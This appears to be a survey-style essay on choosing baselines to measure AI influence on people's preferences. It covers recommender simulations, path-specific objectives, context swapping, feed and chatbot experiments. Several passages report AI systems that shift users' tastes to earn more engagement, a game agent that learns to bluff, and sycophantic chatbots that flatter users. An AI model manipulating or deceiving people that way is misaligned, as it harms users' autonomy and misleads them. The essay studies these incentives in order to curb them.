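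The hardest case is an assistant that someone already relies on. If a man lives alone and his assistant chats with him every morning, he might become withdrawn and stop wanting company if it went silent. That would be his natural trajectory. The unchanged-trajectory constraint would then allow only policies that left him equally withdrawn, and natural-preference scoring would use his preferences in that withdrawn state as its standard.

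Reliance has the opposite effect on the veto rule, making it too easy to pass. Suppose Bob's assistant also manages his medication, and both versions of him would rate any step without that help 200 points lower. The unexposed Bob now rates inaction at −190 a step, and the exposed Bob rates it at −300. They rate an assistant that manages the medication and exposes him to conspiracy theories every time at −100 and +100. Both prefer this to inaction, so it passes. It is also Pareto efficient, because any policy with fewer exposures would be worse for the exposed Bob. An assistant that managed the medication without the conspiracy theories would also pass, but the rule doesn't rank it any higher.

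Carroll and colleagues describe the veto rule as a guarantee that people are better off than if the system did not exist. But the formula compares the system with one that does nothing, and without any assistant, Bob would have found another way to manage his medication. The guarantee holds only when having an inactive system leads to the same outcome as having none.

They acknowledge that inaction is difficult to define in practice. Where it is especially difficult, they advise designers to be even more careful about influence. This is sensible, but it gives no way to choose between 0, −0.098 and −0.130.

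### When the natural course is a bad one

Another objection is that the way people change when an AI system leaves them alone isn't special. A lonely teenager may drift into an extremist group, and a drinker may come to want more alcohol. Under this baseline, a system that prevented either change would count as influencing the person, while one that did nothing would not.

The usual reply is that the baseline detects influence and does not rank outcomes. If a system kept the teenager out of the group, it did influence him, and we can approve of that influence. This reply works if the baseline is used only for measurement. It fails for natural-preference scoring and the unchanged-trajectory constraint, which use the baseline to decide what the system should do. Under the constraint, the system has to let the teenager drift into the group. Under natural-preference scoring, after the point when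 he would probably have joined, the system may do best by sending him the group's videos. Carroll and colleagues accept that neither objective tries to help people become better than they would have been unaided.

The veto rule gives less weight to the natural course, since it only requires the system to do at least as well as inaction. It can still block changes that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has got her moving, she rates being left alone at −100 and being nudged at +100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, so all three objectives treat her as they treat him and leave her on the couch.

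Carroll and colleagues use the pair to argue that if Bob should be left alone and Diana should be nudged, no formula based only on such ratings can be right in both cases. They don't insist on the nudge, which might be paternalistic, and they consider leaving her alone more or less acceptable. But people often sign up with a trainer because they know they won't feel like exercising. Their wish is about which state of mind to be in, and Carroll and colleagues note that in their own model, ratings of what the system does can express such a wish only indirectly.

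## A random or trusted policy as the reference

The random-policy baseline is the path users' preferences would take over time if the system chose what to show them at random. A news feed has no obvious way to do nothing, but its designers can always replace the ranking with random selection. They don't have to decide which page counts as inaction, and a company can run a random feed for a small group of users to see how their preferences change.

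Designers can also compare their system with a trusted, deliberate policy, such as the way a human editor puts together a front page. Random choice can itself serve as the trusted policy, on the grounds that it involves no intent to manipulate anyone.

### Why choose at random?

Carroll and colleagues began their 2022 work on recommender systems by asking how a user's preferences would develop under ideal conditions, where she had direct access to all content, could process all of it, and had full control over how her preferences changed. A real feed shows her only a small selection, which also affects what she expects to see next. Someone who sees mostly political stories may come to believe there is little else to read and adjust her interests to fit.

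There are no users without a recommender to collect data from, so the researchers instead used random slates, where a slate is the list of items a recommender offers at one time. A random slate is as small as any other, but the recommender's goals don't affect which items it contains. The researchers describe this as an approximation to having no recommender.

A random feed stops the recommender from choosing what a user sees, but it only loosely approximates the ideal, in which she chooses from everything available. Suppose she loves chess, and one story in a thousand is about chess. With access to everything, she would find those stories and read them. With a random feed, she would hardly ever see one, and her interest might fade.

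To measure how far a system has moved someone from this baseline, Carroll and colleagues used their distance D, the value of her picks under her current preferences minus their value under the baseline preferences. They penalised her distance from both the random-policy baseline and her starting preferences. Write xₜ for the item she picks at step t, and uₜ, u₀ and uₜʳⁿᵈ for her current, starting and random-policy preferences, all as vectors. The product uₜ·xₜ is her engagement with the item. After rearrangement, the objective is

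maximise E[Σₜ (uₜ·xₜ + ν₁ u₀·xₜ + ν₂ uₜʳⁿᵈ·xₜ)]

They weighted the three terms equally to hedge between different ideas of what is good for the user.

### Users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested this objective in a simulation where preferences and items are points on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an item on the opposite side. Users start with preferences around 130°. The available items are spread evenly around the circle, and a random slate contains every kind in equal proportion.

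The simulated users follow a model adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. At each step, they tend towards convenient preferences, which are easy to satisfy with the items they expect to see. They expect future slates to contain even more of whatever is common in the current one. A recommender can therefore make a preference convenient by showing many items that satisfy it.

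Users are also more predictable near 80° and 270° on the circle, especially near 270°. A predictable user picks items close to her preferences, so she gets more value from the same slate. The researchers built this in so that a recommender that plans ahead would gain by shifting users' preferences.

They compared recommenders that planned ahead, trained by reinforcement learning, with "myopic" ones that maximised only the score at the current step. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated trajectories.

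| Recommender | Engagement | Same items judged by starting preferences | Same items judged by random-policy preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by driving users' preferences away from where they started and into one region. If the same people had used the random recommender instead, they would on balance have disliked what they were now choosing. With the penalty, D measured from the random-policy baseline fell from 8.58 to 0.71.

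Engagement fell by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. The distance from the starting preferences also became negative, at −0.93, which means that users valued their picks less than they would have with their original tastes. Their tastes had changed, and the recommender was still partly serving the old ones.

The total of the three scores rose from about 6.3 to about 16. The penalised system was trained to maximise this total, so the increase shows only that training can reduce distance from the chosen baselines, not that they are the right baselines.

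The random recommender also changed people's preferences. Its users remained fairly spread out but drifted towards the predictable region near 80°, while reinforcement learning drove its users towards the one near 270°, almost opposite. This helps explain why the unpenalised system scored worse when judged by random-policy preferences than by starting preferences.

The random recommender had no goal that could explain the drift. Its users apparently moved toward 80° because predictable people get more out of a mixed slate, and 80° was the nearer of the two regions. Nothing else in the simulation could change their preferences. The "natural" trajectory in this experiment results from both an even mix of items and a tendency to like what is convenient.

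### Estimating the random baseline from records

Calculating the scores in the table requires knowing exactly how the simulated users change. A company would have to learn this from data, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model using 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, keeping a quarter of them for checking. The model was given the slates and the users' choices but not their preferences, and it needed an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. To find the baseline for someone who had already used the system, the model inferred her starting preferences from her later choices, then simulated how they would have developed with random slates.

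The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but got the size of the effect wrong. For the unpenalised reinforcement learner, it estimated the score by random-policy preferences at 2.05, but the true score was −1.09. A company relying on that estimate would have concluded that users would like its picks even with the preferences they would have had under a random policy. A penalised recommender trained entirely on simulated choices still did well with the true users, scoring a total of 15.52 across the three measures.

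The training records suited the task because, in half of the trajectories, the recommender had shown exactly the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. Few companies will have so much data close to the baseline they want to estimate. Carroll and colleagues present the work as a first step and warn that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

### Removing the profit from influence

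A penalty reduces a system's reward when it influences someone. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues instead keeps the system from gaining reward through changes to "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's preferences.

A small example from the paper shows how the objective works. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream is partly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path runs beside a river and would earn 10 points, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path.

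The person's position is the delicate part of this world. Under the path-specific objective, the designers score every plan as though the person were still standing on the path, even if the plan includes pushing them. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round.

In general, let a be the action being judged, ā a default action, and Z the delicate part of the world. Write Z_ā for the way Z would develop after the default. The score of an action is the total reward U that would follow if the agent took the action but Z developed as it would after the default:

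score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The action can still earn reward through its other effects. If Z is a user's interest in politics, a recommender gets credit for finding her a better article, but not for changing that interest to make her easier to please.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, and then took the short path. The objective gives the agent no reason to push the person in or help them out, but the agent can still exploit the change once it has happened. Similarly, a feed that made someone obsessed with politics as a side effect could go on to serve the obsession.

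Unlike a penalty, however, this objective gives the system no incentive to keep people's preferences as they were. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. A system with neither incentive has no reason to interfere when a good argument changes someone's mind, whereas a system penalized for every departure from her starting preferences does, which is how lock-in arises.

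### Three ways to fill in the baseline

To use the objective, designers have to specify how Z develops after the default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to do this. Each gives a different figure for the user in the feed example, whose interest in politics starts at 0.50.

- **Policy baseline.** Designers pick a policy they trust and simulate how the user would change under it. If that policy draws stories at random from a catalogue with 20% politics, her interest after ten steps is 0.403.
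- **State baseline.** Designers skip the policy and write down a rule for how preferences usually develop. If the rule is that her interest closes a tenth of the gap to 0.8 at each step, the result is 0.695, the same as with an empty page.
- **Fixed state.** Designers record her interest at one moment and keep using it, so the figure stays at 0.50.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The state baseline requires only some knowledge of how preferences tend to change. The fixed state is a reasonable shortcut when preferences are unlikely to change much.

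All three methods fail if the baseline depends on the action being judged. Suppose that designers survey users every month and use their average interest in politics as the next month's baseline. A feed that makes users more political this month then changes the baseline used to score it next month. If political users are easier to please, the feed can raise its score by making more users political. The designers removed the direct effect of users' preferences on the score, but the survey lets those preferences affect the score through the baseline, which restores the control incentive.

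The baseline should depend only on things the action cannot affect, even indirectly. It should also not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that training converges to a good policy require a fixed reward function.

The path-specific score is also hard to check, because experiments alone cannot in general establish what it should be, except for effects that take only one step. The score combines what happens after the system acts with the preferences of a user for whom it did not act, and no real user can supply both. Designers therefore need a simulation or extra assumptions.

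### A simulated audience and context swapping

Farquhar and colleagues tested the three versions in a recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender sees which users have turned up and picks a type of article for each. It earns 1 point for each click. Users who get what they like visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they were shown.

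The training method creates the incentive to change users. A population of recommenders learns in parallel, and at regular intervals copies of the most successful ones replace the least successful. A recommender that has made its users more predictable scores better at the next selection, so the method favours recommenders that change people, even though each one learns only from its immediate results.

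Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection made users' interests change faster and further, but only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, selection was associated with smaller changes. A test on a weak recommender could therefore miss an incentive that would affect a more accurate one.

Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for selection. For the fixed-state version, they calculated the score as though users still had their original preferences. For the policy baseline, they simulated the preferences that users would have developed if the recommender had chosen article types at random. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type grew slightly stronger at every step.

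Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell. Users' loyalty to the service, which the researchers had not classed as delicate, changed about as much as before.

But some drift remained under every version, and even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender changes users faster because it keeps showing each of them the same topic, whether or not it gains anything from the change.

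The researchers also compared their method with context swapping, proposed by Krueger and colleagues, in which designers keep moving each recommender to a different copy of the audience. If a recommender makes one audience more predictable, the next recommender to serve that audience benefits, so the first isn't rewarded for the change.

Context swapping worked in the simplest tests by Krueger and colleagues. In one, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. Cooperating lowered its score in the current round but raised it in the next. The researchers wanted the agent to maximise only its current score, which meant never cooperating. Many agents learned to cooperate under selection. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, though agents in one small population still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

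Farquhar and colleagues tried it in their recommender simulation, and it did not work. Preferences drifted less at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. But preferences later drifted more, because experience with many audiences had made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders kept showing people the same topics.

Farquhar and colleagues interpret context swapping as a crude policy baseline, in which the other recommenders' effects on an audience serve as the default. Compared with a random or trusted policy, it has two weaknesses. Each recommender eventually returns to an audience it has already changed, so the incentive to change audiences is weaker but still present. The copies of the audience also diverge over time, so each becomes a less reliable guide to what would have happened in another.

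### When helping requires influence

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) later tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, an agent is either strong or weak, and an opponent wants to attack only if the agent is weak. A weak agent can appear strong by defending its position instead of retreating. During training, the researchers removed the effect of the agent's move on the opponent's decision, so the agent no longer gained by bluffing and learned the best honest policy.

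In the second game, the agent knows a number and the other player has to guess it. The agent usually does best when the guess is right, but occasionally when it is wrong. It can earn points only by affecting the guess. When that effect is removed, every policy scores the same, so the agent learned nothing, not even to report the number honestly.

The result matters for assistants that have to change someone to do their job. If a tutor's designers treat a student's interest in French as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for increasing it. It may still teach her well if some of its reward comes by other routes, such as her test results. If its only reward comes from her learning to love the language, the path-specific objective gives the tutor nothing to optimize.

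Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a second method, called shielding. Training starts from a reference policy that is known to be safe, and replaces it only with a policy that performs better and passes a test for deception. This allowed honest influence in both games. However, the test had to check every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with only a few situations but probably not in a long conversation. Shielding also requires a policy that is already known to be safe.

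### Random is not neutral

If the designers of the feed draw stories at random, the share of politics in the catalogue determines how much politics the user sees. Her interest after ten steps is 0.403 if the catalogue is 20% politics and 0.792 if it is 80%. The feed being judged always shows 50% politics and brings her interest to 0.597.

| Politics in the catalogue | Random-policy baseline after ten steps | Influence of the judged feed |
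|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.403 | +0.194 |
| 80% | 0.792 | −0.194 |

The same feed can count as having raised a user's interest in politics by 0.194 or lowered it by 0.194, depending on stories in the catalogue that it may never have shown her. If exactly half of the catalogue is about politics, the feed counts as having had no influence on average.

Designers also have to decide how the random policy samples content. Carroll and colleagues matched random slates to the mix of available content, while Farquhar and colleagues gave each article type an equal chance. Suppose the feed's catalogue has ten topics, and 80% of the stories are about politics. If designers draw stories at random, the baseline is 0.792. If they draw a topic at random and then a story within it, politics makes up 10% of what she sees and the baseline falls to 0.338.

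The catalogue may also depend on the system being judged. Writers who notice that a feed promotes political stories will write more of them, so a random draw from the catalogue will also contain more politics, which hides some of the feed's effect. This breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the system's own actions, though any single recommendation would change the baseline very little.

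Bob's case shows what can go wrong when designers train a system on such a baseline. Given his ratings, a system that scores by baseline preferences does better by exposing him whenever the baseline gives him more than about a 35% chance of being a conspiracy theorist. A random policy that exposes him with 50% probability at each step puts that chance at 50% after the first step. From the second step onwards, the best policy is therefore to expose him every time, even though the random policy was not designed to change him.

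Psychologists have long known that repeated exposure can change what people like. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which people saw images of invented products in different proportions and found a given shape more attractive the more often they had seen it. A random policy can therefore also change preferences, because it gives the most exposure to whatever is common in the catalogue.

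Language models that simulate users behave similarly. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. They began rating those categories higher, mainly after more than 20 pages, and generally rated very different categories lower. This shows that the simulation can reproduce a known effect, but it is not independent evidence about people.

The effect of a random feed on someone's opinions also depends on how she responds to it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users with different clicking habits. Users who kept to a fixed clicking policy ended up, in the long run, with opinions that closely resembled the mix of recommendations. Users who clicked less over time kept their initial opinions. A random baseline estimated from users who stay engaged could therefore be quite wrong for people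 who would have lost interest.

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that people's ratings depended on the order of recommendations as well as the mix. Crowdworkers read comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. Two groups saw every series equally often, but in a different order. After less than half an hour, the groups' average ratings for one series differed by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84).

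Liu and colleagues chose comics partly because most people have no strong feelings about them, so the effect may be smaller for music or politics. A rating can also fall because someone is temporarily tired of a series. The study didn't test a random recommender, since both sequences were fixed in advance, but it suggests that two random feeds with the same overall mix could leave the same person with different tastes.

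The random-policy baseline is therefore a range of outcomes. If each page of the feed contains ten stories drawn at random from a catalogue that is 20% politics, the user's interest after ten steps averages 0.403, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. If the feed being judged brought her to 0.43, chance alone could easily explain the difference. A company would have to compare many users to detect an influence of that size.

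Random recommendations are still a useful reference when the worry is that a recommender selects content in order to change people. Comparing the recommender with random picks from the same catalogue isolates the effect of the selection. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the catalogue, or of having a feed at all. Kanwal and Tran conclude from a wide range of research that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, and random recommendations also structure what people see.

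### Who vouches for a trusted policy?

Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default action from a trustworthy policy, but their experiment used random choice, which nobody had shown to be safe. A random policy can still show people harmful content, even though it doesn't target their weaknesses. In the simulations of *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), a policy labelled "Unif", apparently uniform random choice, did much worse on harm than the paper's own policy. For action films, the probability of harm was 0.162 under "Unif" and 0.055 under the paper's policy.

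A random policy is barely an option for a chatbot. Random words would be gibberish, and an assistant that can send emails or make payments should not do so at random. Designers could draw at random from a set of sensible replies, but the baseline would then depend on who or what wrote them. If a language model that tends to flatter people wrote the replies, the baseline would include flattery.

The remaining option is a trusted policy, one that someone has examined and accepted. For a tutor, this might be an experienced teacher's lessons, and for a health assistant, the advice a nurse would give from official guidelines. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health services deliberately shape people's preferences and regard this as part of their task. Designers who use a teacher as the reference therefore accept her influence and measure only what the AI system adds to it or takes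 away.

It therefore matters who accepts the reference. A company knows its own system best, but it also benefits from a reference that makes the system look harmless. Suppose it chooses last year's feed, which always showed 80% politics. The baseline is then 0.792, and this year's feed seems to have made users less political, although both feeds may have been poor choices. An outside body could approve the reference instead, but it would need evidence of how the policy affects people over time, and that evidence would have to come from comparing the policy with something else.

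A policy can be trustworthy as a reference without being fit to release. A random feed, for example, might have acceptable effects on people's preferences but be so dull that nobody would use it. Conversely, an assistant may be accurate, polite and pass every test of its individual answers, yet not be a trustworthy reference because nobody has checked how a year of daily use affects people.

Developers of language models already use a reference policy during reinforcement learning, when they commonly penalise a model for straying too far from an earlier version of itself. But this penalty compares the two models' replies, and small differences between replies could add up to a large change in a person who reads them every day. A trusted-policy baseline for judging influence would have to compare the models' effects on people.

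A trusted reference can also become less trustworthy if designers keep renewing it. In the shielding method of Sahbane and colleagues, each better policy that passes the test becomes the new reference. Suppose the company behind the feed does something similar, replacing the reference each year with a new feed that changes a user's interest after ten steps by at most 0.02 compared with the previous one. The first feed shows 50% politics. After five years the share could be about 65%, and a new user's interest would reach 0.697 after ten steps instead of 0.597, although every feed stayed within the limit. The company could prevent this by keeping the first feed as the reference, but after five years that feed would have been made for a different catalogue and public.

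## A world without the system, and how experiments approximate it

The absent-system baseline is what people would want if they had never had the AI system. The no-action, random-policy and trusted-policy baselines instead keep the system and change what it does. If a news feed had never existed, the people who use it would have read something else and talked to friends who didn't have the feed either. People usually have this baseline in mind when they ask whether social media or chatbots have changed anyone's views.

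When someone has come to depend on a system, a baseline in which they never had it gives more sensible answers than one in which it goes silent. If the man who chats with his assistant every morning had never had one, he might have gone on talking to his neighbours. Under the veto rule, the unexposed Bob would veto the assistant, because he values managing his medication some other way at 10 a step, and an assistant that manages it but shows him conspiracy theories at −100.

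### What would replace the feed?

Suppose that without the feed, the user in the feed example would read a newspaper with 30% politics, which would pull on her interest as strongly as the feed does. The feed also affects her through her friends, because some of what they argue about comes from it. While they have the feed, the rest of her life pulls her interest towards 0.8. Suppose it would pull her interest towards 0.7 if nobody had the feed.

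| What happens without the feed | Her interest after ten steps | Influence of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| She sees an empty page, and her friends keep the feed | 0.695 | −0.098 |
| She reads the newspaper, and her friends keep the feed | 0.468 | +0.130 |
| She reads the newspaper, and nobody has the feed | 0.435 | +0.162 |

The first row is the no-action baseline and the last is the absent-system baseline. These two baselines lead to opposite conclusions about whether the feed made her more or less political. The middle row is what researchers would measure if they took the feed away from her alone.

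Write Y(a, b) for her interest after ten steps, where a is 1 if she has the feed and 0 if she reads the newspaper, and b is 1 if other people have the feed and 0 if they don't. The feed's full effect on her then splits into two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

0.162 = 0.130 + 0.032

The first bracket is the effect of her own use, which researchers can measure by randomly assigning individuals to keep the feed or give it up. The second is a spillover, the effect of other people's use on someone who doesn't use the feed. Such an experiment misses the spillover because people in the control group still live among people who have the feed.

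Spillovers also travel through the media, because writers produce more of whatever feeds promote. They travel through competing products too. Someone who gives up one chatbot may switch to a rival, and the experiment then compares two chatbots. Even a person who avoids all chatbots will see AI output, because AI writes a growing share of social media posts, according to research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). And Tappin observes in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that once nearly everybody uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be unavailable because they are talking to one.

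Researchers could capture part of the spillover by taking a feed away from whole towns or circles of friends. But the groups with and without the feed would still have the same national media and competing products.

The baseline can also understate a system's influence. Suppose two companies run identical feeds, and a user who lost one would switch to the other. Removing either feed changes nothing, so by this baseline neither influences her, even if the two together have transformed what she reads. Evaluators therefore have to specify whether the absent system is one product or every product of its kind. Removing more products makes it harder to know what would have taken their place.

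Designers could in principle use this baseline as a constraint on a feed, but the feed would then imitate the substitute, whatever the user wants to read. It would have to show 30% politics, as the newspaper does, to keep her on the path of a newspaper reader whose friends still have the feed. Keeping her on the path she would have followed if nobody had the feed would require 25%, to make up for what she hears from her friends.

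### Comparing one feed with another

Most experiments on feeds leave the platform in place and compare its ranking algorithm with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. When Twitter, now X, introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues (2021) used this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts. They measured amplification, the ratio of a set of tweets' reach among users with the algorithm to its reach among users without it. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

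The finding depends on how the researchers group the tweets. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, point out that amplification could differ between parties when the researchers measured each party as a whole, but party membership made no difference when they measured politicians individually. Amplification measures reach, and a tweet can reach twice as many people without changing what any of them wants.

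For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the same person followed. Each user then answered questions about all of them in random order, including how the tweets affected them. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the chronological ones, and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological selection.

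The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the roughly twenty tweets they had collected, choosing the ten the user most wanted to see. The algorithm's selection was still angrier and more partisan than this feed, but the two did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either political side. The evidence that the algorithm turns people against their opponents therefore depends on using the chronological feed as the baseline. The third feed is a rough baseline, because the algorithm had picked about half of the tweets available for it.

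These were reactions to single tweets, which may fade within the hour. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions after seven weeks, in an experiment that 4,965 users of X completed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
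- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

Neither switch had a significant effect on party allegiance or on hostility between the parties.

The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users who switched it off kept following those accounts, which helps explain why switching it off had so little effect. Among users who had all started on the chronological setting, those who spent the experiment with the algorithm on ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who kept it off. So when a long-time user turns the algorithm off, it still affects what she sees through the accounts she follows.

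The findings warrant some caution because only 24% of participants were using the chronological feed at the start. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but people who seek out that setting may also differ in ways the survey did not cover.

The same mechanism may explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed what people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This kind of experiment measures the effect of removing an algorithm that people have already been using, which can be close to zero even if they changed a good deal when they first started using it.

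### Is a chronological feed neutral?

Stray and colleagues argue that no comparison feed is natural or impartial. Some lawmakers have treated simple sorting rules as harmless, and the proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act in the US would have exempted feeds that sort posts by date, alphabetically or at random. But a chronological feed favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. On Facebook, somebody still has to decide whether it includes posts from groups or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item by date would be almost useless. An earlier version of the platform's algorithm, or a standard one from a textbook, could serve as the baseline instead, but there is no better reason to call either one neutral.

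*The Myth of the Algorithm*, an essay published by the Knight Institute, also objects to using a chronological feed as the baseline. The feed shows posts from accounts that users follow, and they found many of those accounts through the platform's search results, account suggestions and past rankings. If these favoured certain accounts, the baseline includes the same bias, and a comparison with it would not show that bias.

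The essay illustrates this with a simulation of 100 accounts that all post the same kind of material. For 50 rounds, the ranking algorithm gives a few accounts an undeserved boost, and users follow some of the accounts they see. The simulation then compares the algorithm with a chronological feed, using the same ratio as Huszár and colleagues. By then the chronological feed is already full of the favoured accounts, so if the algorithm's current boost is small, the ratio is below 1, which would wrongly suggest that the algorithm is holding those accounts back. Even with a very large boost, the ratio is barely above 1.

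A world without the platforms would not be neutral either, because some other group of people would be choosing what gets attention. Laufer and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*, describe how people such as chief editors and heads of broadcasters used to make these choices. The choices now come from a mix of automated systems and human decisions, on platforms mostly owned by a few companies.

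A comparison feed can still be useful if it isn't neutral. Milli and colleagues chose the chronological feed partly because Twitter users could switch to it. It is the right comparison for a user deciding which setting to pick, or a legislator deciding whether platforms must offer the choice. But it is a poor estimate of what people would think if X did not exist, because it shares the platform's users, their habits and much of its history.

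### Leaving the platform

People who leave a platform lose both the algorithm and the accounts they follow, so experiments on leaving come closer to the absent-system baseline. Allcott and colleagues studied people who deactivated Facebook in 2018, and Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivation reduced political polarization. A later experiment, during the 2020 election, found that deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues think that leaving has political effects that switching off the algorithm does not because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

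Participants in these experiments fill the free time however they like, so researchers don't have to guess what would replace the platform. But someone who leaves for a few weeks while her friends stay may fill her time differently than she would if the platform had never existed. She also keeps the opinions she formed while using it. If those opinions last, as they did for users of X who turned the algorithm off, the experiment will underestimate the platform's past influence on her.

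At the other extreme, researchers can keep the platform and its algorithm and change only one aspect of the feed. In a recent experiment on X, an independent team used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's algorithmic feeds. This changed how people felt about the opposing party. The experiment compares two recommenders that differ in one respect, so it identifies the cause more precisely than the other feed experiments do, but it provides little evidence about the effect of having a feed.

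### What chatbot experiments use as a control

Most experiments on chatbots last only minutes, and their control groups vary even more. In a loneliness experiment that Tappin describes, participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after talking to GPT-3 as after talking to the stranger, and it did not fall in the other two groups. So the chatbot helped relative to YouTube but made no clear difference relative to a stranger. No group spent the time with friends or family, which might have helped more than talking to GPT-3 or a stranger.

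**No conversation.** The simplest control group gets nothing, so the comparison measures the whole effect of being offered a chatbot, including any benefit from the attention. In a four-week trial, for example, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved more among people given a therapy chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list for it. Critics objected that being on a waiting list may make people feel worse, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. But some patients would otherwise wait months for treatment, and the comparison is fair for them.

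Whether ChatGPT appeared to improve people's factual beliefs depended on the control group. People who used it to explore crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did no research, but they did no better than people who searched the internet themselves. Without chatbots, people with questions about vaccines could still use a search engine, so the comparison with internet search is closer to a world without chatbots.

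Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Everyone else had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them of a position on British policy. Because the control group also talked to an AI, the comparison separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of chatting. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the AI systems moved it about 13 points further than the unrelated chat did.

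**A human persuader.** The same experiments included human persuaders of increasing skill. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

| Comparison group | How much further AI moved opinions (points) |
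|---|---|
| Unrelated chat with an AI | about 13 |
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

The AI's estimated effect shrinks by about two thirds between the first row and the last. The last row comes from an experiment that made the AI wait about a minute and a half before each reply and write around 55 words instead of 294. With these limits, the AI did no better than debaters who had been coached on the AI that beat them. Speed and length together therefore account for much of its advantage.

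The human controls in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people whom someone already knows and trusts. Those are often the people a user would have talked to instead of the AI.

An experiment can give the control group written text or a video. Tappin reports that chatbots have a smaller persuasive advantage over static text than over no persuasion, and that the evidence is mixed on whether they are more persuasive than video advertisements. With text as the control, both groups can receive similar arguments, so the difference between them comes closer to the effect of a conversation. The manipulation study used flip cards as this kind of control.

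**A differently trained or instructed model** is the natural control for a developer who wants to know what a design choice does. A study in *Science* used this control to investigate sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one came away more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise.

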